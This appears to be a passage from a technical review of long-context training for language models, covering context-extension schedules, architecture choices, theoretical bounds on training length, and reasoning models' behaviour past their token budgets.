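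Worked solutions written by reasoning models are another source of long text. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, wanted such solutions in every stage of pretraining a small reasoning model, but many ran to more than 10,000 tokens and the first stages used sequences of 4K. To make an example fit, the team cut the end of the reasoning and kept the complete answer. They dropped an example only if its answers alone were too long. The model therefore saw reasoning that stopped partway and was followed directly by the answer. Washbourne and colleagues noticed no obvious damage in later reasoning tests, but they don't report a comparison with a model trained without the cut examples.

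Long documents can also take up a large part of a training update, even when sequences are short. A 100,000-token document fills about twelve 8K-token sequences, and common software puts them next to each other. Sirovatka and colleagues instead kept thousands of documents in memory and filled each sequence from randomly chosen ones. In a small experiment, this cut the gap between the worst and the average loss within an update by 46%. Without this mixing, they needed about twice as many tokens per update to get equally steady training.

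### Growing the window during pretraining

Zhu and colleagues asked whether long sequences are desirable for most of pretraining. They trained models with 120 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens each, varying only the window, the number of tokens that attention could reach, between 512 and 16,384. Models with shorter windows generally did better on nine standard multiple-choice benchmarks. The result held for all three model sizes, with and without RoPE, and for several ways of packing documents, including one that grouped documents on similar topics.

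The experiment shows that training on long windows lowers benchmark scores when the number of training tokens is fixed, and long windows also take more computation. It doesn't show that short windows produce better models for long text, because the benchmark questions are short and don't test what a model learned about distant tokens.

SkyLadder, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, starts with a tiny window and widens it during training. The training sequences keep their full length, but a mask divides each one into blocks and lets tokens attend only within their own block. At training step *t*, the block size is

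$$w(t)=\min\left(w_e,\; w_s+\lfloor \alpha t\rfloor\right),$$

where *w*<sub>s</sub> is the starting size, *w*<sub>e</sub> the final size and α the growth per step. With a start of 32 tokens, an end of 8,192 and α = 1/8, the block grows by one token every eight steps and reaches full size after about 65,000 steps. That took about 64 billion of the 100 billion training tokens. Because the method changes only the mask, the order of the documents stays the same, which avoids the subject shift that comes with sorting by length.

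SkyLadder cut training time by 13% for models with a final 8K window and by 22% for those with a final 32K window. The table compares it with other schedules for 1-billion-parameter models with a 32K window. The long-context score averages results from question answering over 30 documents and some of the RULER tasks.

| Window during training (100 billion tokens) | Standard benchmarks (%) | Long-context tests (%) |
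|---|---|---|
| 32K throughout | 50.7 | 9.7 |
| Steady growth from 32 tokens to 32K | 54.3 | 13.5 |
| Fast growth first, then slower | 54.2 | 14.2 |
| Slow growth first, then faster | 54.7 | 11.5 |
| 4K for 97 billion tokens, then 32K for 3 billion | 52.9 | 2.7 |

The growing window did better on both kinds of test than a constant 32K window. In models with 3 billion parameters and an 8K window, it raised the long-context average from 15.8% to 19.3%. But the average fell from 15.3% to 14.3% in one 1-billion-parameter model with an 8K window, and from 5.8% to 5.1% in a 120-million-parameter model. All these scores are low, so they are weak evidence about how well a capable model would use long text.

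The schedule in the last row resembles what most developers do, and it did very badly on long text. Zhu and colleagues conclude that abruptly changing the window is harmful. But that model also trained on the fewest tokens at long windows, and the schedule with slow early growth, which also left little training at long windows, did worse than steady growth. Too little training at 32K explains both results equally well. Developers have since trained larger models successfully with much bigger jumps.

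### Published training schedules

The table lists the sequence lengths used to train several recent models, in order, and the number of tokens in each stage (B = billion, T = trillion). It adds two schedules, from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026), to those from the Apertus, ZAYA1 and Trinity reports. *DeepSeek-V4* covers two models by the Chinese company DeepSeek that accept 1 million tokens. *K2-Horizon*, by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, covers six open models, the largest with 375 billion parameters.

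| Model | Training lengths | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4K, 16K, 64K, 1M | 33T in total |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 8K, 32K, 128K, 512K | 15.1T at 8K; about 1.9T at longer lengths, most of it at 32K |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4K, 8K, 32K, 64K, 128K, 256K | 15T at 4K; 4T at 8K; 50B–63B at each longer length |
| ZAYA1-8B | 4K, 32K, 128K | 12T at 4K; 1.2T at 32K; 660B of fine-tuning at 128K |
| Trinity Large | 8K, 256K | 17T at 8K; a data set of 117B for 256K |

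The share of long sequences varies widely. Long-context data makes up 0.7% of the tokens for Trinity Large and about 1% for Apertus 1.5 8B. For the largest K2-Horizon model, 11% of pretraining tokens were at lengths above 8K. For ZAYA1-8B, 13% were above 4K, including fine-tuning. Washbourne and colleagues believe that training on many tokens at longer lengths gives a better starting point for later reinforcement learning, and their attention design made this practical by compressing the keys and values.

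Each token in a long sequence also takes more computation to process, so long sequences use a larger share of the computation than of the tokens. By the previous section's estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model, if 1% of the training tokens were in 128K-token sequences, they would account for 4% of the computation. If those sequences were 1M tokens long, they would account for 22%.

This is why DeepSeek used full attention for the shorter lengths and switched to sparse attention at 64K. In some layers, the sparse design merges the keys and values of neighboring tokens into fewer entries, and each query attends only to selected entries plus a small window of recent, uncompressed tokens. Other layers compress much more heavily, but each query attends to all the compressed entries. With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation to generate one token that the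 previous version, V3.2, needs, and 10% of the memory for keys and values.

Most of these developers also raise RoPE's base, the constant 10,000 in the formula for the rotation speeds, when they lengthen the sequences. Washbourne and colleagues raised it to 1 million at 32K tokens and to 5 million at 128K. Like YaRN, raising the base mainly slows the pairs that already rotate slowly. In the LLaMA example with 64 pairs, raising the base from 10,000 to 1 million lengthens the slowest pair's full turn from 54,000 tokens to about 5 million.

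Trinity's design needs no such adjustment because three of every four layers use RoPE within a sliding window, and the fourth attends to the whole text without position encoding. Sirovatka and colleagues found that the model recovered much faster during context extension when they kept the window size fixed and lengthened the context only in the layers that attend to the whole text.

It is unclear whether the training length has to rise in steps. Xu and colleagues used four steps for Apertus 1.5, each starting from the model the previous step produced. For Trinity Large, Sirovatka and colleagues went straight from the pretrained model to the longest length and found no benefit from intermediate steps. Their jump was 32-fold, compared with 8-fold in the SkyLadder test that failed, but they used far more long text and a much larger model.

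### What context extension buys

Metis-1.6 Logos, a 10-billion-parameter model, was pretrained on 805 billion tokens in sequences of 4K. A second stage extended its context using 18 billion tokens of long documents, about 2% as many as in the first stage, packed into sequences of up to 160K. *Think Twice* (Vollmer, 2026) measured the model before and after this extension.

| Metis-1.6 Logos | Before extension | After 12B tokens | After 18B tokens |
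|---|---|---|---|
| Needle test at 128K (%) | 19.5 | 68.8 | 66.9 |
| Loss at the end of 128K documents | 5.69 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| RULER at 4K (%) | 81.9 | 83.6 | 84.5 |
| RULER at 128K (%) | not measured | 58.8 | 60.1 |
| Average of seven short tasks (%) | 62.7 | 62.2 | 62.2 |

The drop in loss corresponds to a fall in perplexity from about 300 to 4.5, so the model went from predicting the end of a long document very poorly to predicting it reasonably well. The small decline on the needle test between 12 and 18 billion tokens is a difference of 7 of the 384 test documents and is probably noise. Most of the improvement evidently came within the first 12 billion tokens. The model still found only two thirds of the hidden facts, and its RULER score at 128K was 24 points below its score at 4K.

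A smaller sister model, Praxis, gained almost as much on the needle test, from 18.0% to 65.6%, but its average on the short tasks fell from 60.3% to 56.4% and its MMLU score dropped by 12 points. Extension can therefore weaken some of a small model's existing abilities. Most layers in both models use Mamba-2 instead of attention, so their results may not carry over to pure Transformers.

Sirovatka and colleagues compared two training lengths on a harder needle test from RULER, in which several hidden facts each have their own key and the model has to return the fact that matches a given key. At a test length of 128K, Trinity Nano, their smallest model, scored 0.38 after training on sequences of 128K and 0.548 after training on sequences of 256K.

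A likely reason is that sequences exactly as long as the target give little practice at the longest distances. A token can attend to something 120,000 tokens back only if it comes after position 120,000. About 8% of the tokens in a 128K sequence meet that condition, compared with 54% in a 256K sequence. So a developer who wants reliable use of 128K may have to pay for training at 256K.

Better data and training settings then raised Nano's score from 0.548 to 0.864, a larger gain than doubling the length had brought. The team used the same test to decide what to change between attempts, so the final score probably overstates the model's improvement on other long tasks. Trinity Mini, with about four times as many parameters, reached 0.888 after training at only 128K.

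Trinity Large, the largest model, trained on sequences of up to 256K tokens and scored 0.994 at that length, 0.976 at 512K and 0.42 at 1M. On this one task, it generalized well to twice its training length but not to four times. The team credits the mix of windowed and position-free layers, together with gated attention, which lets the model turn down the output of an attention head. The layer pattern alone can't explain the result. In the experiment by Vasylenko and colleagues described earlier, a SmolLM3 checkpoint with a similar pattern found no hidden facts at twice its training length until they added dropout. Size, gating or the long extension stage may account for the difference, but no one has tested them separately at this scale.

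### Why some models extend better than others

Vollmer's two models and the three Trinity models differ in many ways. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of model design by training 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning rates. They trained each model on 140 billion tokens in sequences of 4K or 8K tokens, then raised the RoPE base and trained on another 10 billion tokens at 64K.

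The models differed in four main design choices, each used in at least one of the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. Their scores on HELMET at 32K ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

| Design choice | Why developers make it | Effect on HELMET at 32K when changed alone |
|---|---|---|
| QK norm, with normalization after each part of a layer | more stable training | 3.8 points lower when added to the Llama 3 design; 6 points higher when removed from Olmo 3 |
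| Grouped-query attention | less memory in use | 49.1 with 4 sets of keys and values, 52.4 with 8, 54.4 with 32 |
| Sliding windows in three of four layers | less computation and memory | 1–2 points lower |
| Pretraining at 4K instead of 8K | faster training | 1–2 points lower |

QK norm, the most harmful of the four on its own, rescales queries and keys to a standard size before the model multiplies them, which keeps attention scores from growing too large. It may also make it harder for a relevant token to outscore the others by the larger margin that longer texts require.

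Random variation is as large as the smaller effects in the table. Two models with the same design but different random starting weights scored 42.9 and 47.4, so a difference of 1 or 2 points between two runs means little. The 26-point range across all the models is far too large for chance alone to explain.

Most of that range comes from combinations of choices. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by 9 points on average in models with it. The worst model combined sliding windows, grouped-query attention and QK norm. The number of the four choices present in a model explained 67% of the variation in scores, more than a formula that gave each choice its own weight. Models with all four did not do consistently worse than those with three, perhaps because short pretraining and sliding windows limit a model in similar ways.

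Training on more long text did not make up for a poor design. Bertsch and colleagues extended the context of three designs by training them on 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens of long text. All improved, but the worst design after 50 billion tokens still performed worse than the Llama 3 design after 1 billion. They also tried a different recipe on three models, using YaRN and splitting the 10 billion tokens equally between sequence lengths of 32K and 64K. This worked less well than training on all 10 billion at 64K, probably because it left fewer tokens at the longer length, but the designs ranked in the same order.

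These results weaken some of the earlier evidence about context extension. The main results for position interpolation and YaRN came from LLaMA models, and the Llama 3 design turned out to be one of the easiest to extend. A method that needs a few hundred training steps on a Llama model may need more on another design, or give a worse result.

The Trinity models, however, show that the four choices need not prevent good long-context performance. Trinity Large uses QK norm, grouped-query attention and sliding windows, and Trinity Nano combines all three with pretraining at 4K. Large scored almost perfectly on a needle test at 256K, but that test is easier than HELMET, and Large had gated attention and far more parameters and training than any of the 26 models. Nano needed several rounds of better data to reach 0.864, which fits the findings of Bertsch and colleagues better.

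Researchers don't yet agree on which internal features mark a model that extends well to longer sequences. Many Transformers give the first few tokens of a text a large share of attention whatever they contain, a pattern called an attention sink. One explanation is that attention weights must add up to 1, so when no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere. In the 26 models, stronger sinks were associated with better long-context scores. But Zhu and colleagues found that SkyLadder weakened and delayed sinks while improving most scores, and they took the weaker sinks as a good sign. Sink strength is therefore not a reliable test of a new design.

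### Choosing a design before the long stage

Developers extend the context at the end of pretraining, after training one design on trillions of tokens. Bertsch and colleagues tested whether the measurements developers routinely take before then could have predicted poor long-context performance. The table shows how much of the variation in later HELMET scores at 32K each measurement explained.

| Measured before extension | Variation explained |
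|---|---|
| Average of 16 standard benchmarks | 17% |
| Training loss at the end of pretraining | 29% |
| HELMET at 8K | 32% |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text, the best of 11 text samples | 39% |

None is a good predictor, and the 26 models had nearly the same scores on the standard benchmarks. The loss during the extension was an even worse predictor, explaining 6% of the variation. A developer who compares designs by loss and ordinary benchmarks could pick the one that loses half its long-context score and not find out until the end.

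A trial extension was the measurement that worked. Bertsch and colleagues pretrained two model designs and extended copies of each after 70 billion, 140 billion, 280 billion and 2 trillion tokens. The gap between the designs was smaller at 70 billion tokens but stayed fairly constant from 140 billion on, so they trained the other models to 140 billion. Their 26 models took about 170,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 6,500 each. A trial of 150 billion tokens, including the extension, is about 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run.

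A developer with a few candidate designs can therefore test each one, and repeat the tests with new starting weights where the results are close. The results also suggest being sparing with the choices that save memory or computation. Each of the four has a benefit, and removing QK norm from a model that normalizes after each part of a layer made training diverge. But a developer who needs grouped-query attention to serve the model cheaply should be cautious about adding sliding windows and QK norm as well, or at least test the combination first.

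Short pretraining sequences look like one of the safer ways to save computation. In the 26 models, they lowered scores by only a point or two after extension, and in SkyLadder's tests they saved a lot of computation and improved results on standard benchmarks. But both experiments stopped well short of current context windows. Bertsch and colleagues extended their models to 64K tokens and mainly compared scores at 32K, so a developer aiming for a million tokens would have to run trials at longer lengths, which would have a much higher cost per token.

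## Can the necessary training length be calculated?

For a few simple kinds of rules, theorists can calculate a training length such that an ideal learner, given the right answers for inputs up to that length, will get every longer input right. No general formula can exist for Transformers with two or more layers unless their numerical precision is limited, and the lengths calculated under that limit are far too large to use. The theory is more useful for deciding whether a developer should divide a fixed number of training tokens into many short examples or fewer long ones.

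### Two rules that agree on every short string

Suppose a model trains on strings of up to 20 bits, each labeled "yes" if it has an odd number of ones and "no" otherwise. Parity fits this data, but so does a rule that follows parity except that it answers "no" whenever there are more than 20 ones. The two rules agree on all of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits and first disagree on a string of 21 ones. Neither more short examples nor a better training method can distinguish the rules, so whichever one the model learns would be wrong if the other were the true one.

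A learner can avoid this problem only by ruling out some rules in advance, usually by preferring simple ones. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) formalize this by assigning each rule a complexity, such as the length of the shortest program that computes it. Only finitely many rules have complexity *c* or less, so there is some length, which they call the length complexity, by which any two of these rules disagree on at least one string. A learner that sees the answers to all strings up to this length and returns the simplest rule that fits them will find the right one, and no learner can guarantee this with shorter strings.

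For finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and switch between a fixed number of states, the length complexity is at most 2*c* − 2, where *c* is the number of states. Parity needs two states, so if the learner knows that two states are enough, strings of up to two bits are sufficient to identify the rule. The rule with the exception needs 21 states, and if the learner has to allow for that many, the bound rises to 40 bits. The necessary length therefore depends on both the task and the alternatives that the learner has to exclude.

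### RASP-L and C-RASP

To apply this idea to Transformers, researchers need to know which rules are simple *for a Transformer*. They use small programming languages descended from RASP, a 2021 language whose operations imitate those of a Transformer's layers.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) introduced RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP. A RASP-L program can change each token separately, or it can collect information from earlier tokens that meet some condition, as attention does. It has no loops or branches, and each line needs at most one Transformer layer. One task in the paper is counting from one number to another, so the prompt "2 5" should produce 2, 3, 4, 5. A short program, whose steps don't depend on the length of the count, finds the two numbers after the most recent start marker and looks at the last token written. If that token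 equals the end number, the program stops, and otherwise it writes the next number. Models whose longest training counts had at least 60 numbers were almost perfect on counts of up to 150.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjecture that a Transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single Transformer must be able to solve the task at every length, a short RASP-L program for the task must exist, and the training data must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. The third condition excludes rules like parity with an exception that the training data don't show. Counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying distinct tokens all have short programs, and models extrapolated on these tasks. According to *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024), nobody knows a RASP-L program for ordinary addition,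 parity or copying text with repeated tokens, and models failed to extrapolate on these. When Zhou, Bradley and colleagues changed the input and scratchpad formats of addition and parity so that short programs existed, the models extrapolated.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues conjecture only a correlation and don't claim that a trained model's weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) disputes that a short program makes a task easy to learn, arguing that a large Transformer with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically until one happens to help. RASP-L is also too loosely defined to prove that a task has no program in it.

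C-RASP, where the C stands for counting, fixes the last problem. A C-RASP program can check which symbol stands at a position, count how many positions so far satisfy a condition, and compare sums of such counts. For example, it can check that brackets are balanced and never nested more than four deep. At every position, the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones must lie between 0 and 4, and at the end it must be 0. This program has depth 2, since it counts brackets at each position and then checks that no position broke the rule. Yang and colleagues note that C-RASP can express exactly what Transformers can compute if they round their numbers to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside attention.

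### From "eventually" to a number

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) proves a formal version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each context size *n*, the learner picks a nearly simplest Transformer among those that give the right answers up to length *n*/2. The measure of simplicity adds up the numbers of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and a penalty for attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then for every *n* above some threshold the chosen Transformer is also right up to length *n*, twice its training length.

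The proof uses the fact that Transformers below a given complexity can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake on some string, and the learner discards it once the training length reaches the shortest such string. The theorem guarantees that this threshold exists but doesn't give its size, which could be 50 tokens or 50 trillion. It covers learned absolute positions and NoPE, and it assumes attention scores that grow with the logarithm of the length, the remedy for dilution described earlier.

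Two groups then calculated thresholds for small models. Chen, Ma and Li considered one-layer programs that answer "yes" when

$$a\cdot(\text{number of ones})>b\cdot(\text{length})+d .$$

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *d* = 0, the program checks whether more than half the bits are ones. If *a*, *b* and *d* can be whole numbers up to *T*, training strings of length proportional to *T*² are enough. For a restricted kind of two-layer program, the bound is *T* raised to a power that grows with the number of heads in the first layer, so each additional head can multiply the necessary length.

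Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, worked with Transformers directly and allowed a small error ε. They take any long string and construct a short one that makes the model behave in nearly the same way, mainly by keeping the proportions of the different tokens. Two models that agree on all short strings must then nearly agree on long ones. For one layer, the sufficient length is of the order of

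$$\max\left\{2^{\,p/\gamma},\ \frac{M^2\,\Delta^7\,V^6\,\tau^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

where *p* is the number of bits of precision, γ the smallest gap between two different attention scores, *M* the size of the weights, Δ the period of the position encoding, *V* the number of different tokens and τ the range of the model's local position information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *V*⁶ alone is 10³⁰, while a whole pretraining run uses about 10¹³ tokens. The formula gives a length that is certainly enough, though, and a much shorter one may do.

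Izzo and colleagues tested the direction of these effects on small models. One task was to average the tokens at every *p*-th position, and another was to find earlier places in the text that match the last few tokens and report what followed them. Beyond the training length, the error rose and then leveled off. This plateau was lower after training on longer strings and higher when the task had a longer period or a larger vocabulary, as the formulas predict. The answer in both tasks is a proportion, so a small inaccuracy stays small, unlike when adding numbers.

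They also give an example in which no training length is enough. If short texts use one half of the vocabulary and long texts use the other half, a model trained only on short texts learns nothing about long ones, and the switch can come at any length. Real data have a milder version of this problem, since long documents differ from short ones in subject matter.

### Why no formula works from two layers on

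Yang and colleagues showed in 2026 that, in the general case, no algorithm can take the size of a C-RASP program and return a sufficient training length, even for programs of depth 2. Each program has a sufficient length, but as program size increases, the longest length needed grows faster than any computable function.

Their proof uses a result of Chen, Ma and Li. If someone could calculate a sufficient length, a computer could decide whether two programs always give the same answer by running both on every string up to that length. So if no computer can decide this, no one can calculate the length.

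Yang and colleagues show that deciding it would also solve an impossible problem about Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations with whole-number solutions. Mathematicians have known since the work of Yuri Matiyasevich that no algorithm can tell for every such equation whether it has a solution. Any of these equations can be broken down into steps of the form *x* = 5, *x* + *y* = *z* or *x* · *y* = *z*. A string can represent the values of the variables by how often each letter occurs. Addition is easy, because a C-RASP program can compare the count of *x* plus the count of *y* with the count of *z*. For multiplication, the program accepts only strings with a certain pattern. The string for 3 · 2 = 6 is

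xxx zzzy ZZZY zzzy ZZZY

with three x's, two y's and six z's. At every y, the program checks that the z's outnumber the Z's by exactly the number of x's. At every Y, it checks that z's and Z's are equal in number. This forces each block to have the same size as the x block, so the number of z's must be the product.

The program for a whole equation joins such strings with separators and checks that each variable has the same count in every part. It accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and none otherwise. An algorithm that could tell whether any two programs always give the same answers could therefore compare this program with one that rejects every string, and so decide whether any Diophantine equation has a solution, which is impossible.

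This is consistent with the earlier bounds for two layers because those bounds cover more restricted cases. The programs that Chen, Ma and Li considered can't use constants such as the "at most 4" in the bracket example, and Izzo and colleagues limited how sharply a layer's output can change when its input changes slightly.

Real computers also round the numbers inside attention to a fixed number of bits. A Transformer can then count only up to some threshold, and a sufficient training length can again be calculated. Yang and colleagues prove that this length grows exponentially with the size of the program or model, and that in the worst case a shorter length is not enough. For example, a program that accepts only texts with exactly a million a's needs 20 binary digits to store that number, but the shortest text that distinguishes it from a program that rejects every text is a million tokens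 long.

### A few long strings or many short ones

All these results assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. There are about a million 20-bit strings, and far more 100-bit strings than anyone could store. In October 2026, Henry and colleagues calculated what happens when a model sees only a random sample. They studied fixed-precision Transformers without position encoding and with any number of layers.

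As such a model reads a string, its internal state changes only a limited number of times and never returns to a state it has left. For example, a model checking whether a text contains an *a*, later a *b*, and later another *a* moves forward at each of these events and then stays in the final state. Henry and colleagues apply this to a pair of models, a "teacher" that computes the right answers and a trained "student". After at most *C* changes, the two models have either already disagreed or never will. A string that takes the pair through all these changes shows everything the models can do on longer text.

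In random text with an alphabet of *s* letters, each token causes the next change with a probability of at least 1/*s*. The chance that a string of *K* tokens has gone through all of them is therefore at least

$$a_C(K)=\Pr\left[\mathrm{Bin}\left(K,\tfrac1s\right)\ge C\right],$$

the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* independent tries. If the student fits *N* random training strings of up to *K* tokens, its error rate on strings of *any* greater length is, with high probability, at most

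$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{B}{N\,a_C(K)},$$

where *B* depends on the size of the models and the confidence required. The error bound thus falls in proportion to the number of samples times the chance that a sample is long enough to be informative.

For two letters and *C* = 10, a ten-token string is informative only if every token causes a change, which has a probability of 1/1,024 (about 0.001). At 20 tokens, the probability that a string is informative is 0.59, so doubling the length cuts the number of samples needed about 600-fold. The table assumes that 1,000 very long strings would be enough.

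| Longest training string (tokens) | Chance of being informative | Strings needed | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 | 0 | no guarantee | – |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024,000 | 10.2 million |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6,600 | 99,000 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1,700 | 34,000 |
| 25 | 0.89 | 1,130 | 28,000 |
| 40 | 0.9997 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Below the threshold, the theory gives no guarantee for any number of samples. Just above it, adding a few tokens per string greatly reduces the number of strings needed. Past about 25 tokens, making strings longer wastes tokens, because nearly all strings are already informative. Henry and colleagues show that a length of *s* times *C*, here 20, always gives an error bound within a factor of two of the best possible for the same total number of tokens. They also construct tasks on which the error depends on the number of samples times the share that are informative, so this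 dependence isn't just a weakness of the proof.

They tested the prediction with ordinary gradient training on three kinds of tasks. The models had to detect whether a string contained a given number of alternating blocks of a's and b's, whether every letter of an alphabet had appeared, or which tokens had previously followed the current one. The second task shows most clearly why length matters. With a 15-letter alphabet, about 80% of random 62-token strings contain every letter, but only about three in a million 15-token strings do, so a model trained on the shorter strings would get almost no positive examples.

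Henry and colleagues varied the length and number of training strings and tested the models on strings five times as long. For a fixed number of training tokens, the most accurate models had usually trained on fewer, longer strings. The models received a correct answer at every position, so longer strings gave them more answers to learn from. But longer strings still helped when the researchers held the number of answers constant.

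More complex tasks needed both longer strings and more of them, as the theory predicts. The trained model's size had no consistent effect, although the bound gets worse as the model grows. Henry and colleagues ran ten seeds per setting and kept only the runs with perfect training accuracy, so some results come from very few runs.

### What carries over to real training

The calculated numbers don't apply to real models. One of the two formulas for *C* raises the number of values that the computer's number format can represent to a power slightly above the size of an attention head. For a 16-bit format and a head size of 128, the result has more than 600 digits. The other formula grows very quickly with the vocabulary. Even with *C* = 10, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would give a recommended length of a million tokens, because the theory assumes random text in which the decisive token may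 be as rare as any other. Henry and colleagues say they can predict how the requirements grow but not realistic values for a particular model.

The learners are also idealized. Henry and colleagues' main learner draws random weights until it finds a set that fits all the training data. This favors solutions that many sets of weights produce, and gradient training may do something similar. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) calculated the share of all weight settings that solve a task exactly at length *n* in single-layer models. The share doesn't shrink with length for reporting the first symbol. It shrinks like 1/(*n* log *n*) for deciding which symbol is in the majority and like 1/*n*³ for looking up the symbol at a given index, and it is zero for parity. In earlier experiments, models had extrapolated worse on tasks where the share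 shrinks faster. Zhu and Chiang then changed the model to remove one source of error in the index task, and accuracy at ten times the training length rose from 60% to 85%.

The distinction between tasks that have a program and tasks that don't has held up best. Jobanputra, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) report in *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* that across a range of formal tasks, models trained in the ordinary way extrapolated when a C-RASP program with position information existed and failed when none did. But Yang and colleagues, citing models that extrapolated from 50 to 150 tokens or from 40 to 500, observe that performance always degrades eventually. The theory also doesn't explain why runs that differ only in their starting weights extrapolate so differently, as they did in the addition experiments.

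None of these bounds covers RoPE either. Henry and colleagues extend theirs to attention heads that see only the most recent tokens, but the guarantee becomes much weaker. With two letters, two layers and a window of four tokens, the guaranteed chance of progress falls from 1/2 per token to 1/512 per block of nine tokens.

Still, the prediction that more data can't make up for too short a training length matches what happens in practice. In the 2021 addition experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, adding training examples beyond a certain number made little difference, but using longer examples helped.

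This is consistent with the SkyLadder experiments, in which short windows improved scores on standard benchmarks. Most of what a model needs to answer those short questions probably appears within a few hundred tokens of text. In the formula, that would mean the threshold is low and nearly every training sequence is already informative, so longer sequences only reduce the number of separate examples. In the table, going from 25 to 40 tokens raises the total cost by about 40% for the same guarantee. By contrast, Henry and colleagues measured accuracy on strings five times longer than those in training, on tasks where a short string often doesn't contain the deciding event. The comparison is only an analogy, because web text is not a random string and nobody has measured the threshold for a natural task.

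## Why must reasoning models go beyond the lengths they were trained on?

Reasoning models must go beyond their training lengths because developers train them with a fixed limit on reasoning length, and some problems need more reasoning than any limit that is practical for training. Most models gain little from reasoning past their training limit, even when the sequence is still well within their pretraining length. The most successful remedies split the reasoning into short stretches and pass only a summary or the last few thousand tokens from one to the next, so the model can reason for longer without processing a longer sequence.

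### Rewards for finishing in time

Developers usually teach a model to reason with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. In a typical set-up, the model writes eight chains of thought for each mathematics problem, none longer than a thinking budget of, say, 24,000 tokens. The program gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong answer or one that ran out of tokens. A common method called GRPO then compares each reward *r* with the average for the same problem:

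$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes an answer more likely if its *A* is positive and less likely if its *A* is negative. If two of the eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the others. If all eight fail, their rewards are the same and there is no difference to learn from.

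Suppose one of the six failures would have reached the correct answer after 30,000 tokens. It still gets −0.58, so training discourages it as much as a hopeless attempt. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Cache* that this penalty on long answers teaches models to stop near the training budget. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, one of the models they studied, accepts sequences of 262,144 tokens, yet 99% of its solutions to a set of contest problems ended within 16K. Its developers have not published the training budget, and Wu and colleagues inferred 16K from where the solutions ended, so this result is evidence that the model stops early but doesn't establish the cause.

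A short token budget does the most harm on hard problems. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *e3* that a model trained on such problems with a short budget must answer before it has explored enough, and so learns not to explore.

### What happens past the budget

Setlur and colleagues tested several open reasoning models on AIME 2025, an American high-school mathematics contest, with up to 32K tokens per problem, about 1.5 to 2 times the token budgets used in their training. Accuracy hardly improved between 16K and 32K tokens.

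Unfamiliar positions are unlikely to be the cause, because such models are usually pretrained at lengths two to four times the reasoning budget. The models had processed positions beyond 16K many times in documents written by others, but they had little or no training in continuing their own chain of thought at that length. Wu and colleagues describe text in this range as often repetitive and verbose.

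Some of the repetition begins during training. In *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning and counted the different short runs of tokens in each answer. The answers grew longer, but the number of different runs grew more slowly, so part of the extra length was repetition. Small models that learn from a larger model's solutions can also fall into a loop and use up their whole token budget without answering, according to *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026).

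Wang and colleagues also explain why it is hard to lengthen reasoning through reinforcement learning alone. They prove that the chance of writing an answer of *L* tokens is less than (1 − ε)<sup>*L*−1</sup>, where ε can be thought of as the smallest chance of stopping at any token. With ε at 1 in 5,000, this limit is 4% at 16,000 tokens and 0.2% at 32,000. Long answers are therefore rare in the training samples, so the model has little chance to learn from them. Their remedy penalizes wrong answers shorter than a target length, as well as repetition. It improved results by an average of 4.4% on tasks like those in training and 2.7% on others.

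### Why harder problems outgrow any budget

Setlur and colleagues use a simple probability model to show what longer thinking can achieve. Suppose a reasoning model makes repeated independent attempts at a problem, each of which fails with probability *p*, and always recognizes a correct answer. The chance that it has not found one after *k* attempts is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. The table applies this to attempts of about 2,000 tokens each.

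| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Solved within 16K tokens | Within 32K | Within 256K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 92% |
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 23% |

Much harder problems need much longer reasoning, so users will bring some that exceed whatever length budget a developer sets.

The model assumes that answers are easy to check, and longer thinking helps much less when they aren't. Setlur and colleagues trained a small Llama model on two tasks. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the Llama model was better at checking a proposed equation than at finding one. After training with budgets of 512 to 1,024 tokens, it kept improving at 8 to 16 times the budget. On multiplication of long numbers, which it could not check well, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by at most 2%. When the researchers first fine-tuned it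 on solutions that included checking steps, it also improved on multiplication beyond its training budget.

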